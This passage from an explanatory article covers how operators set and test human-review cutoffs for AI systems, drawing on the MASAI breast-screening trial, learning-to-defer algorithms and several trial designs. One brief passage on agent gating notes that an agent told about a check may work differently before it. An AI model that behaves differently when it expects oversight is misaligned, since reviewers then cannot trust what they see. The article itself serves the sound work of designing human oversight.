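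An operator can also change how much the AI marks for attention within each case. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) compared people who labelled videos by hand with people who worked from the suggestions of either a "zealous" or a "restrained" AI. Both assisted groups worked faster than the unassisted group and found a larger share of what they were supposed to label. The two AIs differed in what they suggested, not in which videos people checked, so the study did not test an escalation cutoff.

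### MASAI: one radiologist or two

Targets are rare in breast screening. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every scan. The MASAI trial tested a rule based on an AI system's score for each scan, from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more.

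Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this rule or to standard screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

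| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

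Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They recalled almost the same number of women without cancer (772 and 765).

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported rule if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result met that test. This does not prove that the rule reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

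AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers occurred, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, or never have caused illness. Operators who count the errors that reviewers correct can likewise overstate the benefit of review, because customers or later checks might have caught some of those errors anyway.

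MASAI also shows how large a trial must be when the outcome is rare. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

The trial is strong evidence that this rule is a good replacement for having two radiologists read every scan, but it can't show whether 10 is the best cutoff. In the AI group, scans scoring 9 were all assigned to one reader and scans scoring 10 were all assigned to two. The trial therefore can't show whether a second reader would have found more cancers among scans scoring 9, or whether a higher cutoff would have saved more work without missing many more cancers.

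The women in the standard group don't fill this gap. The researchers could run the AI on their scans afterwards and pick out those that scored 9, but the two radiologists who read these scans hadn't seen the AI's score or marks. Comparing these scans with similar ones in the AI group would mix the effect of the second reader with the effect of the AI's help. For the same reason, the trial can't show how many of the additional cancers were found because of the marks and how many because a score of 10 made radiologists look harder.

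Cutoffs of 9 and 10 differ only for scans that score 9, so a trial could compare them by giving all radiologists the AI's help and randomly assigning those scans to one reader or two. The trial would still need to screen a great many women, because only some scans score 9 and few of those women have cancer.

Combining MASAI with other screening trials does not answer the question either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools it with two others and gets a ratio of 1.13 for cancers found (0.83 to 1.55), but advises readers not to use the figure because the trials addressed different questions. Of the other two, ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists with AI, and AI-STREAM gave AI support to radiologists in Korea, where only one person reads each scan. Because the trials used AI in different roles, a difference between their results would not show the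 effect of a cutoff.

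## Algorithms that learn the cutoff while the system runs

A trial that randomly assigned breast scans scoring 9 to one radiologist or two would keep using both arrangements until it ended or a monitoring board stopped it. A program can instead adjust the cutoff as results come in, escalating more of the cases where reviews keep finding errors. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, designed such a program, KL-PBD, for a language model that answers questions with help from human experts.

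Each answer comes with a confidence level. In the paper's tests, the model answers every question 20 times, the system keeps the most common answer, and the level depends on how many of the 20 agree with it. KL-PBD decides whether to release or escalate an answer using only this level and the length of the experts' queue. Escalated questions join the queue, and KL-PBD gets a label (right or wrong) only once an expert has dealt with them. It gets no label for the answers it releases, which is the problem of selective labels again.

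### The full cost of one more review

Let *h* be the chance that an answer at a given level is right, *c* the cost of an error, and *M* the full cost of one more review. As in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's formula, escalation is cheaper when

*h* < 1 − *M*/*c*.

In their formula the cost of a review is a fixed amount, but here *M* also includes the delay that a review causes for other cases:

*M* = *c*<sub>exp</sub> + E[*V*(next queue if escalated)] − E[*V*(next queue if released)].

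*c*<sub>exp</sub> is the cost of the expert's time, and *V* is the expected cost of everything afterwards, assuming the best decisions. The program calculates *V* backwards from the last case, when the only remaining cost is clearing the queue.

Suppose the retailer pays $2 for a review, an employee finishes one every two minutes, and each minute of delay costs 25 cents per claim. An error costs $40. If no claims are waiting, *M* is $2, and the retailer should escalate any claim with less than a 95% chance of being right. If 12 claims are waiting, a new one has to wait 24 minutes, which adds $6. *M* is then $8, and the threshold falls to 80%. *M* would be higher if more claims joined the queue behind the new one, because each of those would wait two minutes longer. If the retailer uses a risk score that gives the chance of an error, the cutoff rises from 0.05 to 0.20.

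*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in a model without learning, where the best cutoff on a risk score never falls as the backlog grows. Reviewer speed matters for the same reason. Saketos and colleagues used invented accuracies to simulate an expert who had a fixed chance of finishing a review before the next question arrived. Raising that chance from 20% to 80% raised the average threshold from 27% to 76% and the share of correct final answers from 77% to 96%.

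The threshold applies to the accuracy at each confidence level, which doesn't always rise with confidence. In some of the tests, the best policy escalated answers at one level and released answers at a lower one, which a single cutoff on the confidence score cannot do.

### How early luck can stop the learning

The program has to estimate *h* for each level from the labels it gets. The obvious estimate, a running average, can be badly wrong.

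Suppose the AI system is right about 70% of the claims at some level, and the threshold is 80%. The retailer should review these claims, but there is a 70% chance that the AI is right about the first one reviewed. The running average is then 100%, so the program starts releasing claims at this level. Released claims get no labels, so unless claims already in the queue change the average, it stays at 100% however many errors follow. An estimate that is too low tends to be corrected, because it leads to more reviews and so to more labels.

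KL-PBD avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate, which starts at zero. After *n* labels with an average of *ĥ*, the estimate is the lowest accuracy *q* that satisfies

*n* × kl(*ĥ*, *q*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*.

*T* is the number of cases the program expects to handle. The function kl, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly an accuracy of *q* would explain the observed average:

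kl(*ĥ*, *q*) = *ĥ* log(*ĥ*/*q*) + (1 − *ĥ*) log((1 − *ĥ*)/(1 − *q*)).

With 100,000 cases, one correct answer leaves the estimate close to zero, and ten in a row raise it only to 25%. Reaching 80% takes 63 correct answers in a row, and reaching 95% takes 273. A level with 70% accuracy has about a one in six billion chance of getting 63 in a row.

The program calculates *M* from the same pessimistic estimates, so it may overestimate how much work the experts will have later and release some answers that it should have escalated.

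### Regret

Researchers judge such programs by their regret, the expected extra cost compared with the best policy for someone who knew every level's accuracy from the start:

*R*<sub>T</sub> = E[total cost with the program] − E[total cost with the best policy].

The best policy faces the same queue, so regret measures only the cost of having to learn. With *K* confidence levels, Saketos and colleagues prove two bounds for KL-PBD:

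- *R*<sub>T</sub> = O(*K* log *T* / *γ*), if every level's accuracy is either equal to the threshold or at least *γ* away from it, for all the thresholds the best policy might use.
- *R*<sub>T</sub> = Õ(√(*KT*)), whatever the accuracies are.

The symbol O means "grows no faster than", and the tilde means the bound leaves out logarithmic factors. When the number of cases rises from 10,000 to 100,000, log *T* grows by a quarter and √*T* roughly triples. Either way, the average regret per case shrinks towards zero. Saketos and colleagues also prove that, in general, no program can do much better than these rates.

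Levels close to the threshold take the longest to classify, but misclassifying them does little harm. In a simulation with 10 levels and 200,000 questions, regret was highest, equivalent to about 1,600 wrong answers, when the accuracies were about 2 percentage points from the threshold. It was 439 at 8 points and 250 at a quarter of a point.

### Tests on maths and medical questions

Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD on school maths, competition maths and medical exam questions, using small language models from the Qwen family. No human experts took part. The labels came from the answer key, and a simulated expert had a 35% chance of finishing a review before the next question arrived. The penalty for a review was a quarter of the penalty for an error, and each question in the queue added 3% of the error penalty per round.

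The table gives the average regret, counted in wrong answers, for one model, Qwen3-4B, after 100,000 questions. The "bolder variant" of KL-PBD needs fewer labels before it starts releasing answers.

| Method | School maths | Competition maths | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Bolder variant | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Running average | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Taking the confidence score as the accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
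| Bolder variant, ignoring the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |

On the medical questions, the confidence score was nearly useless. Even when all 20 of the model's answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time, so taking the score at face value worked poorly. On competition maths the score was informative, and taking it at face value without any learning did better than KL-PBD, though not better than the less cautious variant. An operator with a well-calibrated score may therefore gain little from a cautious learning program, at least over 100,000 cases.

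The running average did badly because of runs with early luck. When a still smaller model answered the competition maths questions, the running average's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs. The runs that escalated least had the most regret. An operator who tried this method once could easily get a good result and conclude that it was safe.

Allowing for the queue matters only if a queue forms. On the medical questions, the two versions of the bolder variant performed identically when the expert finished every review before the next question. When the expert had only a 20% chance of finishing a review before the next question, regret after 50,000 questions was 36 for the version that allowed for the queue and 8,605 for the one that ignored it.

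### When reviews also train the AI system

KL-PBD does not change the language model. In content moderation, reviewers' decisions often help train the software that handles unreviewed posts, so each label is more useful than it is in KL-PBD. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a program that decides whether to keep or remove each post, which posts to send for review, and which of those the reviewers should see first.

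If the program already knows how harmful each type of post tends to be, their rule sends a post for review when

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*.

Here *r* is the expected loss per period from leaving the software's decision unreviewed, *ℓ* is how long the post will stay relevant, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant *β* sets how long a queue the platform will accept. A post that will stay relevant for months can be worth adding to a longer queue than one that will be relevant for only a day.

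Suppose one post arrives every minute and a reviewer needs two minutes for each. A fixed cutoff leaves the reviewer with nothing to do if every post falls on the unreviewed side. If every post falls on the other side, the queue grows until posts are no longer relevant when someone reviews them. In the worst case, the regret per period of a fixed cutoff grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime, while that of Lykouris and Weng's rule grows with the square root of that lifetime.

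If the program has to learn how harmful each type is, a cautious estimate like KL-PBD's is no longer enough. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, and videos stay relevant for a much shorter time. The program assumes the worst plausible loss for each type, but text posts still have the longer queue, and the scheduling rule favours long queues. Reviewers will then almost certainly never see a video, so the program gets no data on videos and leaves them all up.

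Their solution is a second queue that holds one post at a time and takes priority. The program uses it for types of post that it can't yet confidently classify as harmful or harmless. Reviewing a video may prevent less harm today than reviewing a text post, but it improves the decisions on all later videos.

This matters to the retailer if it retrains its AI system on reviewed claims. A rare kind of claim, such as a refund on a gift card, might never be worth reviewing for its own sake, and the system would then never learn to handle it.

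### Experts who are wrong and accuracy that changes

Both programs assume that reviewers are always right. If they aren't, the program can settle on a bad rule and never find out.

In the retailer's middle band, 10% of claims are wrong. If employees catch 60% of these errors and wrongly change 2% of correct decisions, each review loses $0.32 on average. The employees change the decision on 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 2% = 7.8% of claims, and KL-PBD would count all of these changes as errors by the AI system. It would estimate the system's accuracy at about 92%, below the 95% threshold, and keep escalating the claims, losing the retailer $640 a week. More reviews would make the estimate more precise but would not stop the loss.

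Leaving aside spoiled decisions, the retailer could use a threshold of 1 − *M*/(*kc*) if it knew the catch rate *k*. But the program can't learn *k* from the employees' own decisions, so someone has to check some of the reviewed claims independently. These checks supply correct labels that don't come from the reviewers, which *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) lists among the requirements that operators often cannot meet.

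KL-PBD also assumes that the accuracy at each level never changes. Suppose it has learned that one level is 97% accurate and now releases everything there. If an update to the AI system lowers the accuracy to 85%, the program gets no labels that would reveal the change. The bolder variant is a little safer, because its estimate for a level slowly falls as unreviewed cases accumulate, which can lead to new reviews. Feedzai (2022), a company that detects financial fraud, warns that reviewers may also behave differently in response to a new system for assigning cases.

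Wang and Rachev allow the AI system's reliability to change, but they assume the operator always knows how reliable it currently is. In their model, the cutoff on the risk score should fall when reliability gets worse, provided the extra cost of errors outweighs the extra cost of congestion. This condition may fail if reliability stays low long enough for congestion to become the bigger problem.

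They also show when no cutoff can work. Suppose the retailer's safety standard requires 1,000 reviews in a normal week and 3,000 in the one week in ten when the system is unreliable. The average is 1,200 a week. A team that can do more than 1,200 will catch up after the bad weeks, but one that can do only 1,100 will fall further behind over time unless the retailer relaxes its standard.

A third assumption is that the costs are known. The retailer knows what a review costs but may have only a rough idea of what a minute's delay costs, and the program's decisions depend on that figure. In another simulation by Saketos and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in the cost of waiting reduced the share of questions escalated from 50% to 23% and the share of correct final answers from 91% to 81%.

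### Compared with a fixed trial

The main advantage of a learning program is that it makes fewer poor decisions while it learns. Suppose reviewers are perfect, there is no queue, and the retailer tests review on 20,000 claims at one confidence level by reviewing a random half. If the AI system is right 70% of the time, each unreviewed claim costs $12 on average and each reviewed one costs $2, so the trial costs $100,000 more than reviewing everything. KL-PBD would lose almost nothing, because it starts by reviewing everything and would continue to do so in this case.

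If the system is right 99% of the time, review wastes $1.60 a claim, and the trial wastes $16,000. KL-PBD, set up for 100,000 claims, would stop after about 560 reviews, wasting roughly $900. A trial can also stop early if the results are this clear, which would narrow the gap.

A trial has the advantage of not requiring perfect reviewers. If the retailer follows every claim to its true outcome, the trial measures what review by its actual employees achieves, including the errors they miss. KL-PBD would treat the employees' mistakes as correct decisions, so a retailer that has never measured its catch rate should start with a trial.

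A trial also leaves a better record than KL-PBD does for comparing rules later. KL-PBD always makes the same choice given the same level, queue and history. The other action has zero probability, so positivity fails and inverse-probability weighting cannot be used. Claims at the same level are sometimes treated differently because the queue length changed, but busy hours may bring different kinds of claims, and the outcomes of many released claims are unknown. The recorded accuracies can also mislead, because the program stops reviewing a level after good results, some of which are luck.

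The retailer could combine the two approaches by having software reverse a random 5% of the program's decisions and record the odds. If someone finds out what happened to the released claims, the retailer could use weighting to compare rules, although claims that share a queue would still affect one another. The random reviews would also reveal a fall in accuracy at levels the program had stopped checking. With 2,000 claims a week at a single level, the reversals would cost about $1,000 a week if the system is right 70% of the time, and $160 if it is right 99%.

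## A trial for an AI system, worked through

The retailer could run a trial to find out whether to lower its cutoff from 0.8 to 0.5. The trial described here is hypothetical and uses the same invented figures as the earlier examples.

### A lottery in the middle band

Claims that score 0.8 or more would still all get a review, and claims below 0.5 would still get none. Software would send a random half of the claims in between to a reviewer. Statisticians call this a tie-breaker design. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) examines its use in customer loyalty schemes and scholarships, where giving out every reward by lottery would be hard to justify. In one of its examples, a trial of student aid in Nebraska, all the top-ranked students received aid, the bottom-ranked students received none, and a lottery decided for those in the middle.

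They compared the design with regression discontinuity, assuming that outcomes follow one straight line with treatment and another without it. If half of all subjects get the treatment and a share Δ of them, in the middle of the ranking, take part in the lottery, the design is

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as efficient as a single cutoff. In other words, a study with a single cutoff would need that many times as many subjects to be equally precise. The figure is 1.6 if a third of subjects are in the lottery and 4 if everyone is. Owen and Varian also give formulas for lotteries away from the middle. Applied to the retailer's lottery, which covers the 70th to the 90th percentile of scores, they give a figure of about 2.3 for estimating how the benefit of review changes with the score.

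The lottery also removes the need to extrapolate, because the retailer would have reviewed claims at every score from 0.5 to 0.8. For about $140 a week, it could extend that range by giving claims below 0.5 a 1% chance of review. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) supports this kind of change. It finds strong advantages in departing from the usual three treatment probabilities (0%, 50% and 100%) when fewer than half of the subjects can have the treatment.

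The lottery in the middle band adds about 1,000 reviews a week. If reviewers catch 75% of errors, it saves the retailer $280 a week while the trial runs. If they catch only 60%, it loses $320 a week.

### How many claims the trial needs

The retailer wants a good chance of detecting a net saving of $0.28 per reviewed claim. The number of claims this takes depends on how much losses vary from claim to claim:

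- Without review, 10% of claims cost $40 and the rest cost nothing. The variance is 40² × 0.10 × 0.90 = 144.
- With review, 4.3% of decisions are still wrong (2.5% that reviewers missed and 1.8% that they spoiled). The variance is 40² × 0.043 × 0.957 = 65.8. The $2 cost of a review adds nothing to this, because it is the same for every reviewed claim.

The number needed in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (144 + 65.8) / 0.28² ≈ 21,000.

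The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the saving if it is real (80% power). At 2,000 claims a week, collecting the 42,000 claims would take 21 weeks.

The trial is long because the saving is small and most losses are $0 or $40. A saving of $1 a claim would take less than two weeks to detect if losses varied as much.

The retailer can learn sooner where in the band review starts to save money. Suppose again that the error rate rises steadily from 5% at a score of 0.5 to 15% at 0.8. After four weeks, the retailer could fit separate lines to the losses on reviewed and unreviewed claims. The gap between the lines would typically show that review saves $1.82 at the top of the band, give or take about $1, and loses $1.26 at the bottom, give or take about 80 cents. The retailer would not yet know whether reviewing the whole band saves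 money, but it could place the best cutoff between about 0.57 and 0.67. This estimate assumes the lines are straight, which the retailer can check because it has reviewed and unreviewed claims throughout the band.

### What a claim-by-claim trial misses

The retailer could instead randomise the cutoff, as ExTENd did for heavy drinking days. Each claim would get a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.8, and the retailer would compare the average loss over all the claims in each arm. The two cutoffs treat only a fifth of claims differently, so the average difference shrinks from $0.28 to $0.056. Detecting an effect one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many claims. All 10,000 claims a week now count instead of 2,000, so the trial takes five times as long, or 105 weeks, if losses vary equally across the bands. (It would take about 67 weeks if 3% of claims below 0.5 are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of errors above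 0.8, because losses would then vary less.)

A longer trial is worthwhile only if it measures something the lottery does not. The main candidate is how a heavier workload affects the claims that reviewers already check. A trial that assigns cutoffs claim by claim cannot measure this, however long it lasts, because both arms share the same reviewers.

Suppose that going from 1,000 to 3,000 reviews a week would reduce the share of errors above 0.8 that reviewers catch from 80% to 75%. In a trial with half of the claims under each cutoff, reviewers handle about 2,000 a week and catch perhaps 77.5% of those errors in both arms. The comparison between arms therefore misses the decline, and the estimated saving is $560 a week. With all 3,000 reviews, the extra missed errors above 0.8 would cost $600 a week, leaving the retailer $40 a week worse off.

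Internet engineers have had this problem with real traffic. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) describes a limit on bitrate, the speed at which data is sent, that reduced congestion when applied to whole networks. In an ordinary randomised test, the limit appeared not to reduce congestion, because limited and unlimited traffic shared the same capacity.

Limited staff can also make a useful service look ineffective. Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, modelled trials in which people join a queue for help, such as a call from a support worker when they stop taking their medicine. If the number of staff is fixed, enrolling more people eventually lengthens the waits and shrinks the effect, so a larger trial can have less power than a smaller one. One trial they cite found no benefit from a support programme for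 heart attack survivors, but a later analysis found that patients whom staff reached quickly were more likely to start taking their medicine again. Boutilier and colleagues recommend that every such trial report how quickly people got the service. An operator should also report waiting times and reviews per employee alongside the effect of a cutoff.

### Separate teams or alternating weeks

One remedy is to divide the reviewers as well as the claims. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) describes how LinkedIn does this with advertising budgets. Suppose an advertiser already spends its whole $100 budget. Better matching of adverts to users can't increase that total, but in an ordinary test it would shift spending from users without it to users with it, and so appear to raise revenue. LinkedIn avoids this by splitting each budget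 between the arms, which then work like two separate markets.

The retailer could divide its claims at random between two teams, each with its own queue. One team would use a cutoff of 0.8 and the other 0.5. If the retailer would hire more reviewers after lowering the cutoff, the 0.5 team should be larger by the same proportion. Otherwise, the teams should be the same size.

One team might be better than the other, so the teams should swap cutoffs regularly. To keep readers comparable in the MASAI trial of breast screening, the radiologist rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read scans from the AI-supported group or the standard group, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The same 16 radiologists worked on the trial throughout, with separate lists of scans.

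The other remedy is to apply a single cutoff to all claims each week, choosing that week's cutoff at random. Researchers used such *switchback* experiments as early as the 1930s to test diets for dairy cows, and delivery and ride-hailing companies use them now.

A switchback has to allow for carryover. If the retailer raises the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 on a Monday, reviewers may spend that day clearing the previous week's backlog, which would make the higher cutoff look worse than it is. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, study systems in which such effects fade steadily but never disappear. With the standard analysis, the experiment must run about eight times as long to halve the error. Discarding the results from a "burn-in" period after each switch reduces that to a little more than four times as long. The retailer might discard each Monday's results.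 However, if reviewers become less attentive only after months of seeing fewer errors, weekly switching will miss the effect even if the retailer discards Mondays.

The number of switches also limits what a switchback can show. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that these experiments produce many observations but few independent assignments. The retailer would process 60,000 claims in six weeks. But with three weeks under each cutoff there are only 20 possible schedules, so even the most favourable result would have a one in 20 chance of arising by luck.

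Li, Johari and colleagues (2023) show in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion* that modelling the queue yields more information from the same switchback. They study how prices affect the number of customers a service handles. To use this approach, the retailer would also need a model of how reviewers' accuracy changes with the queue, and it doesn't have one.

Measuring the retailer's total saving this way is probably impractical. Chance alone gives the weekly loss a standard deviation of about $800, while the expected saving is $560 a week. If nothing else differed between weeks, the switchback would take about 67 weeks. If holidays and sales add variation with a standard deviation of $1,000, it would take more than three years.

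Measuring the catch rate above 0.8 directly is much easier. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 errors under each cutoff. At 300 errors a week, that means about eight weeks in total, or somewhat longer to allow for differences between weeks. The retailer could therefore use the lottery to measure the benefit of review in the middle band, and a short switchback to measure how much the extra work harms review above it. Because the switchback would show how reviewers perform at the full 3,000 reviews a week, the retailer should also check the catch rate in the middle band during the switchback.

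### Blind checks of the outcome

The 21-week estimate assumes that the retailer finds out whether each of the 42,000 decisions was right. If it relied on complaints instead, it would get the wrong answer even if errors were equally likely to come to light in both arms, because it would count only part of the benefit of review but all of its cost. If a third of errors came to light, the recorded loss would be $1.33 for an unreviewed claim and $2.57 for a reviewed one, so review would appear to lose $1.24 a claim.

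The retailer should randomly sample decisions from both arms at the same rate and have an auditor check each one. The auditor should see the customer's evidence and the final decision, but not the risk score, the reviewer's notes or anything else that shows whether a person reviewed the claim. Otherwise, an auditor who expects errors in unreviewed claims may look harder for errors there. MASAI's radiologists knew which group each scan belonged to, but the trial used a cancer registry and laboratory tests on tissue samples to establish which women had cancer.

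Only audited claims count towards the sample size. If auditors check 500 claims a week instead of 2,000, the trial takes 84 weeks.

For refunds, another method requires less auditing because the log keeps the system's original decision. Reviewers overturn that decision on 9.3% of the claims they see, correcting an error on 7.5% and introducing one on 1.8%. Review doesn't change the decision on the rest, so auditors could look only at the overturned ones. They would see the two decisions in random order, with no sign of which came from the reviewer, and pick the right one. About 14,400 reviewed claims would then be enough, and auditors would check only about 1,340 of them.

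At 1,000 reviews a week, this takes about 14 weeks. The retailer would still need the unreviewed claims to measure anything that doesn't depend on the decision, such as whether customers shop elsewhere after waiting for a review.

### A trial for a long agent run

The cheaper method doesn't work for an agent that keeps working after a review, so the company has to compare different runs.

Suppose engineers can review a software agent's work at step 20 or just before deployment. When each run starts, software randomly assigns it one of those review times and a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.8. If the run's score reaches the assigned cutoff at the assigned time, the agent stops and waits for review. The software then randomly chooses whether one or two engineers will do the review. This is the hybrid design from health research, with reviewers in place of coaching.

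With 1,800 runs, the numbers might look like this:

| Review time | Cutoff | Runs assigned | Runs that reach the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 20 | 0.8 | 450 | 45 |
| Step 20 | 0.5 | 450 | 135 |
| Before deployment | 0.8 | 450 | 72 |
| Before deployment | 0.5 | 450 | 162 |

The company compares the cutoffs using all 900 runs assigned to each, including those that never reached the cutoff and those that crashed before step 20. It compares the review times the same way. The loss for each run should include the engineers' time, the cost of delay and the cost of repairing any damage that appears within, say, a month.

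If losses have a standard deviation of $150 a run, detecting an average difference of $20 between the two cutoffs, or between the two review times, takes about 1,770 runs. The company may also want to know whether lowering the cutoff saves $20 more at step 20 than it does before deployment. Detecting that takes about 7,060 runs, because the company has to estimate the effect of the cutoff separately at each time and then compare the two estimates.

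Only the 414 runs that reach their cutoff are useful for comparing one engineer with two, and the trial could reliably detect only a difference of at least about $41 per reviewed run. Most of these runs come from the groups with the lower cutoff, so the result would apply mainly to work that looks moderately risky.

If tasks are safe to repeat, the company can reduce the variation by running the same task under several rules. *agent-risk* (2026) describes such a test, in which automatic gates, rather than human reviewers, stopped runs. Agents attempted each of 400 tasks with no gate, with a gate they had not been told about, and with a gate they had been told about. Comparing the last two conditions matters for human review too, because an agent that expects a check at step 20 may work differently before that step.

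The company should also keep following the runs that reviewers stop, because these can still lead to harm. For example, an engineer might reject an agent's change and then make the same mistake by hand. In another part of the agent-risk work, replaying 1,000 logged runs predicted that a stopping gate would leave a harm rate of 3.9%, and the rate in 1,000 live runs was 3.0%. The prediction counted the 372 runs that the gate stopped before any harm as harmless. If about 16% of those had led to harm anyway, the predicted rate would have reached 10%.

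### Cases that always get a review

Some cases should not be randomised. In the refund trial, claims that score 0.8 or more always get a review. In the agent trial, the company could require a review whenever the score reaches 0.95, and an engineer's approval before any irreversible action, whichever group the run is in.

MASAI shows how much protection a small category can provide. The AI system flagged about the top 1% of scans as "extra high risk", and the radiologists had instructions to recall the women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Among the first 80,000 women, these scans contained 56% of the cancers that AI-supported screening found.

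Such a rule means the trial can't show what would happen in these cases without review. It also narrows the difference between the groups, because some runs get a review whichever of the tested rules applies. The company should therefore set the limit high enough that the rules it is testing still differ meaningfully.

### When to stop early

Managers will want to look at the results before the trial ends, and ordinary statistical tests don't allow for this. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, explain that a test's 5% risk of a false alarm holds only if the experimenter fixes the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps checking and stops at the first significant result can more than double that risk within 10,000 observations. If the experiment has no time limit, a false alarm is certain eventually.

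Johari and colleagues developed tests that stay valid however often people check the results. A related approach uses e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as a gambler's winnings. The gambler bets against the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect. The game is fair if that hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

Suppose auditors in the refund trial check both arms at the same rate. If review makes no difference to errors, each error they find is equally likely to come from either arm. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each error is found, bets 40% of the money that it will come from the unreviewed arm. The money grows by 40% if it does and shrinks by 40% if it doesn't. In a fair game, the chance of *ever* turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. So the retailer can check after every error and stop at $20, with at most a 5% risk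 of a false alarm.

With the figures used here, about 70% of errors come from the unreviewed arm. If 26 of the first 37 errors do, the $1 grows to about $23, which could happen within a couple of days if auditors check every claim. The retailer would quickly know that review prevents errors, but it would still need months to find out whether review prevents enough of them to cover its cost. The stopping rule therefore has to be based on the net saving, which is what the retailer wants to know.

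In simulations in *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values* (2025), tests that allow results to be checked at any time stopped trials early only about half the time when the treatment worked, even though the trials were designed for 80% power. Those that stopped early typically did so after about half of the planned sample. The paper recommends using such tests to monitor a trial, alongside the planned final analysis. Companies already use similar methods for routine product tests. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes an Adobe service that lets customers monitor their experiments continuously.

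The retailer also needs a safety limit that doesn't depend on the comparison. MASAI's researchers decided in advance that they could halt the trial if AI-supported screening found 3 or fewer cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. The interim rate was well above that limit, and the trial continued. The hospital also monitored the recall rate throughout, since a fall could have meant radiologists were missing cancers. For refunds, the limit might be a 15% error rate among unreviewed claims in the middle band. If the rate is clearly above that, the retailer should start reviewing every claim in the band.

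### When the model changes

A model may well be replaced by a newer version during a 21-week trial. The simplest precaution is to fix the model version throughout. If an operator calls the model by a general name, the provider can point that name to a newer version at any time, and the operator may not notice. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, repeated some runs about five months later under such a name, and so could not separate the effects of different configurations from changes over time.

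If the retailer has to update the model during the trial, it should switch both arms at the same time and record which version handled each claim. Comparisons between the arms within each version will then still be fair. The retailer can pool the results if review has a similar effect under both versions, although a short period under the new version may not reveal a change in that effect.

The score needs a separate check because an update can shift it. The retailer can run both versions on a set of stored claims and adjust the boundaries of the lottery so that it still covers similar claims. MASAI's researchers planned to store the trial's mammograms to test later versions of the AI against the known outcomes. They also say any hospital using such a system needs to monitor its performance.

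Stored scans can show whether a new version would give the cancers high scores, but not how radiologists would respond to it. For the same reason, the retailer should keep a small lottery running after the trial for, say, 5% of claims in the middle band. When a new version arrives, the retailer can raise that share for a few weeks to get new evidence without starting over.

### Harms too rare to measure

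Suppose the retailer worries about an error so serious that even one in 100,000 claims would be too many, such as sending a customer's bank details to a stranger. If it observes *n* claims and no such error, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the value *p* at which

(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

For small rates, the answer is very close to 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 claims without an event. The trial leaves 1,000 claims a week unreviewed in the middle band, so this would take nearly six years. If one event occurred, the number needed would rise to about 474,000 claims.

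Comparing two rules is even harder. If the rate is two in 100,000 without review and one in 100,000 with it, a trial needs about 2.4 million claims in each arm to detect the difference.

The blind audits don't help much here, because a random sample of 5% of claims would miss 95% of these events. The retailer needs to check every claim for this kind of error, for example by automatically comparing the account that received the money with the one on file.

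For harms like these, the decision about review has to rest on other evidence, such as tests with planted errors or an analysis of how the error could happen. Tests with planted errors can measure how often reviewers notice the problem, but not how often the AI system causes it. If a single event would be a disaster, the case should always get a review, whatever the average saving in the trial.

### Whether it is right to withhold review

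Some people will object that the trial deliberately lets errors reach customers. In the unreviewed half of the middle band, about 100 decisions a week will be wrong, and reviewers could have corrected 75 of them.

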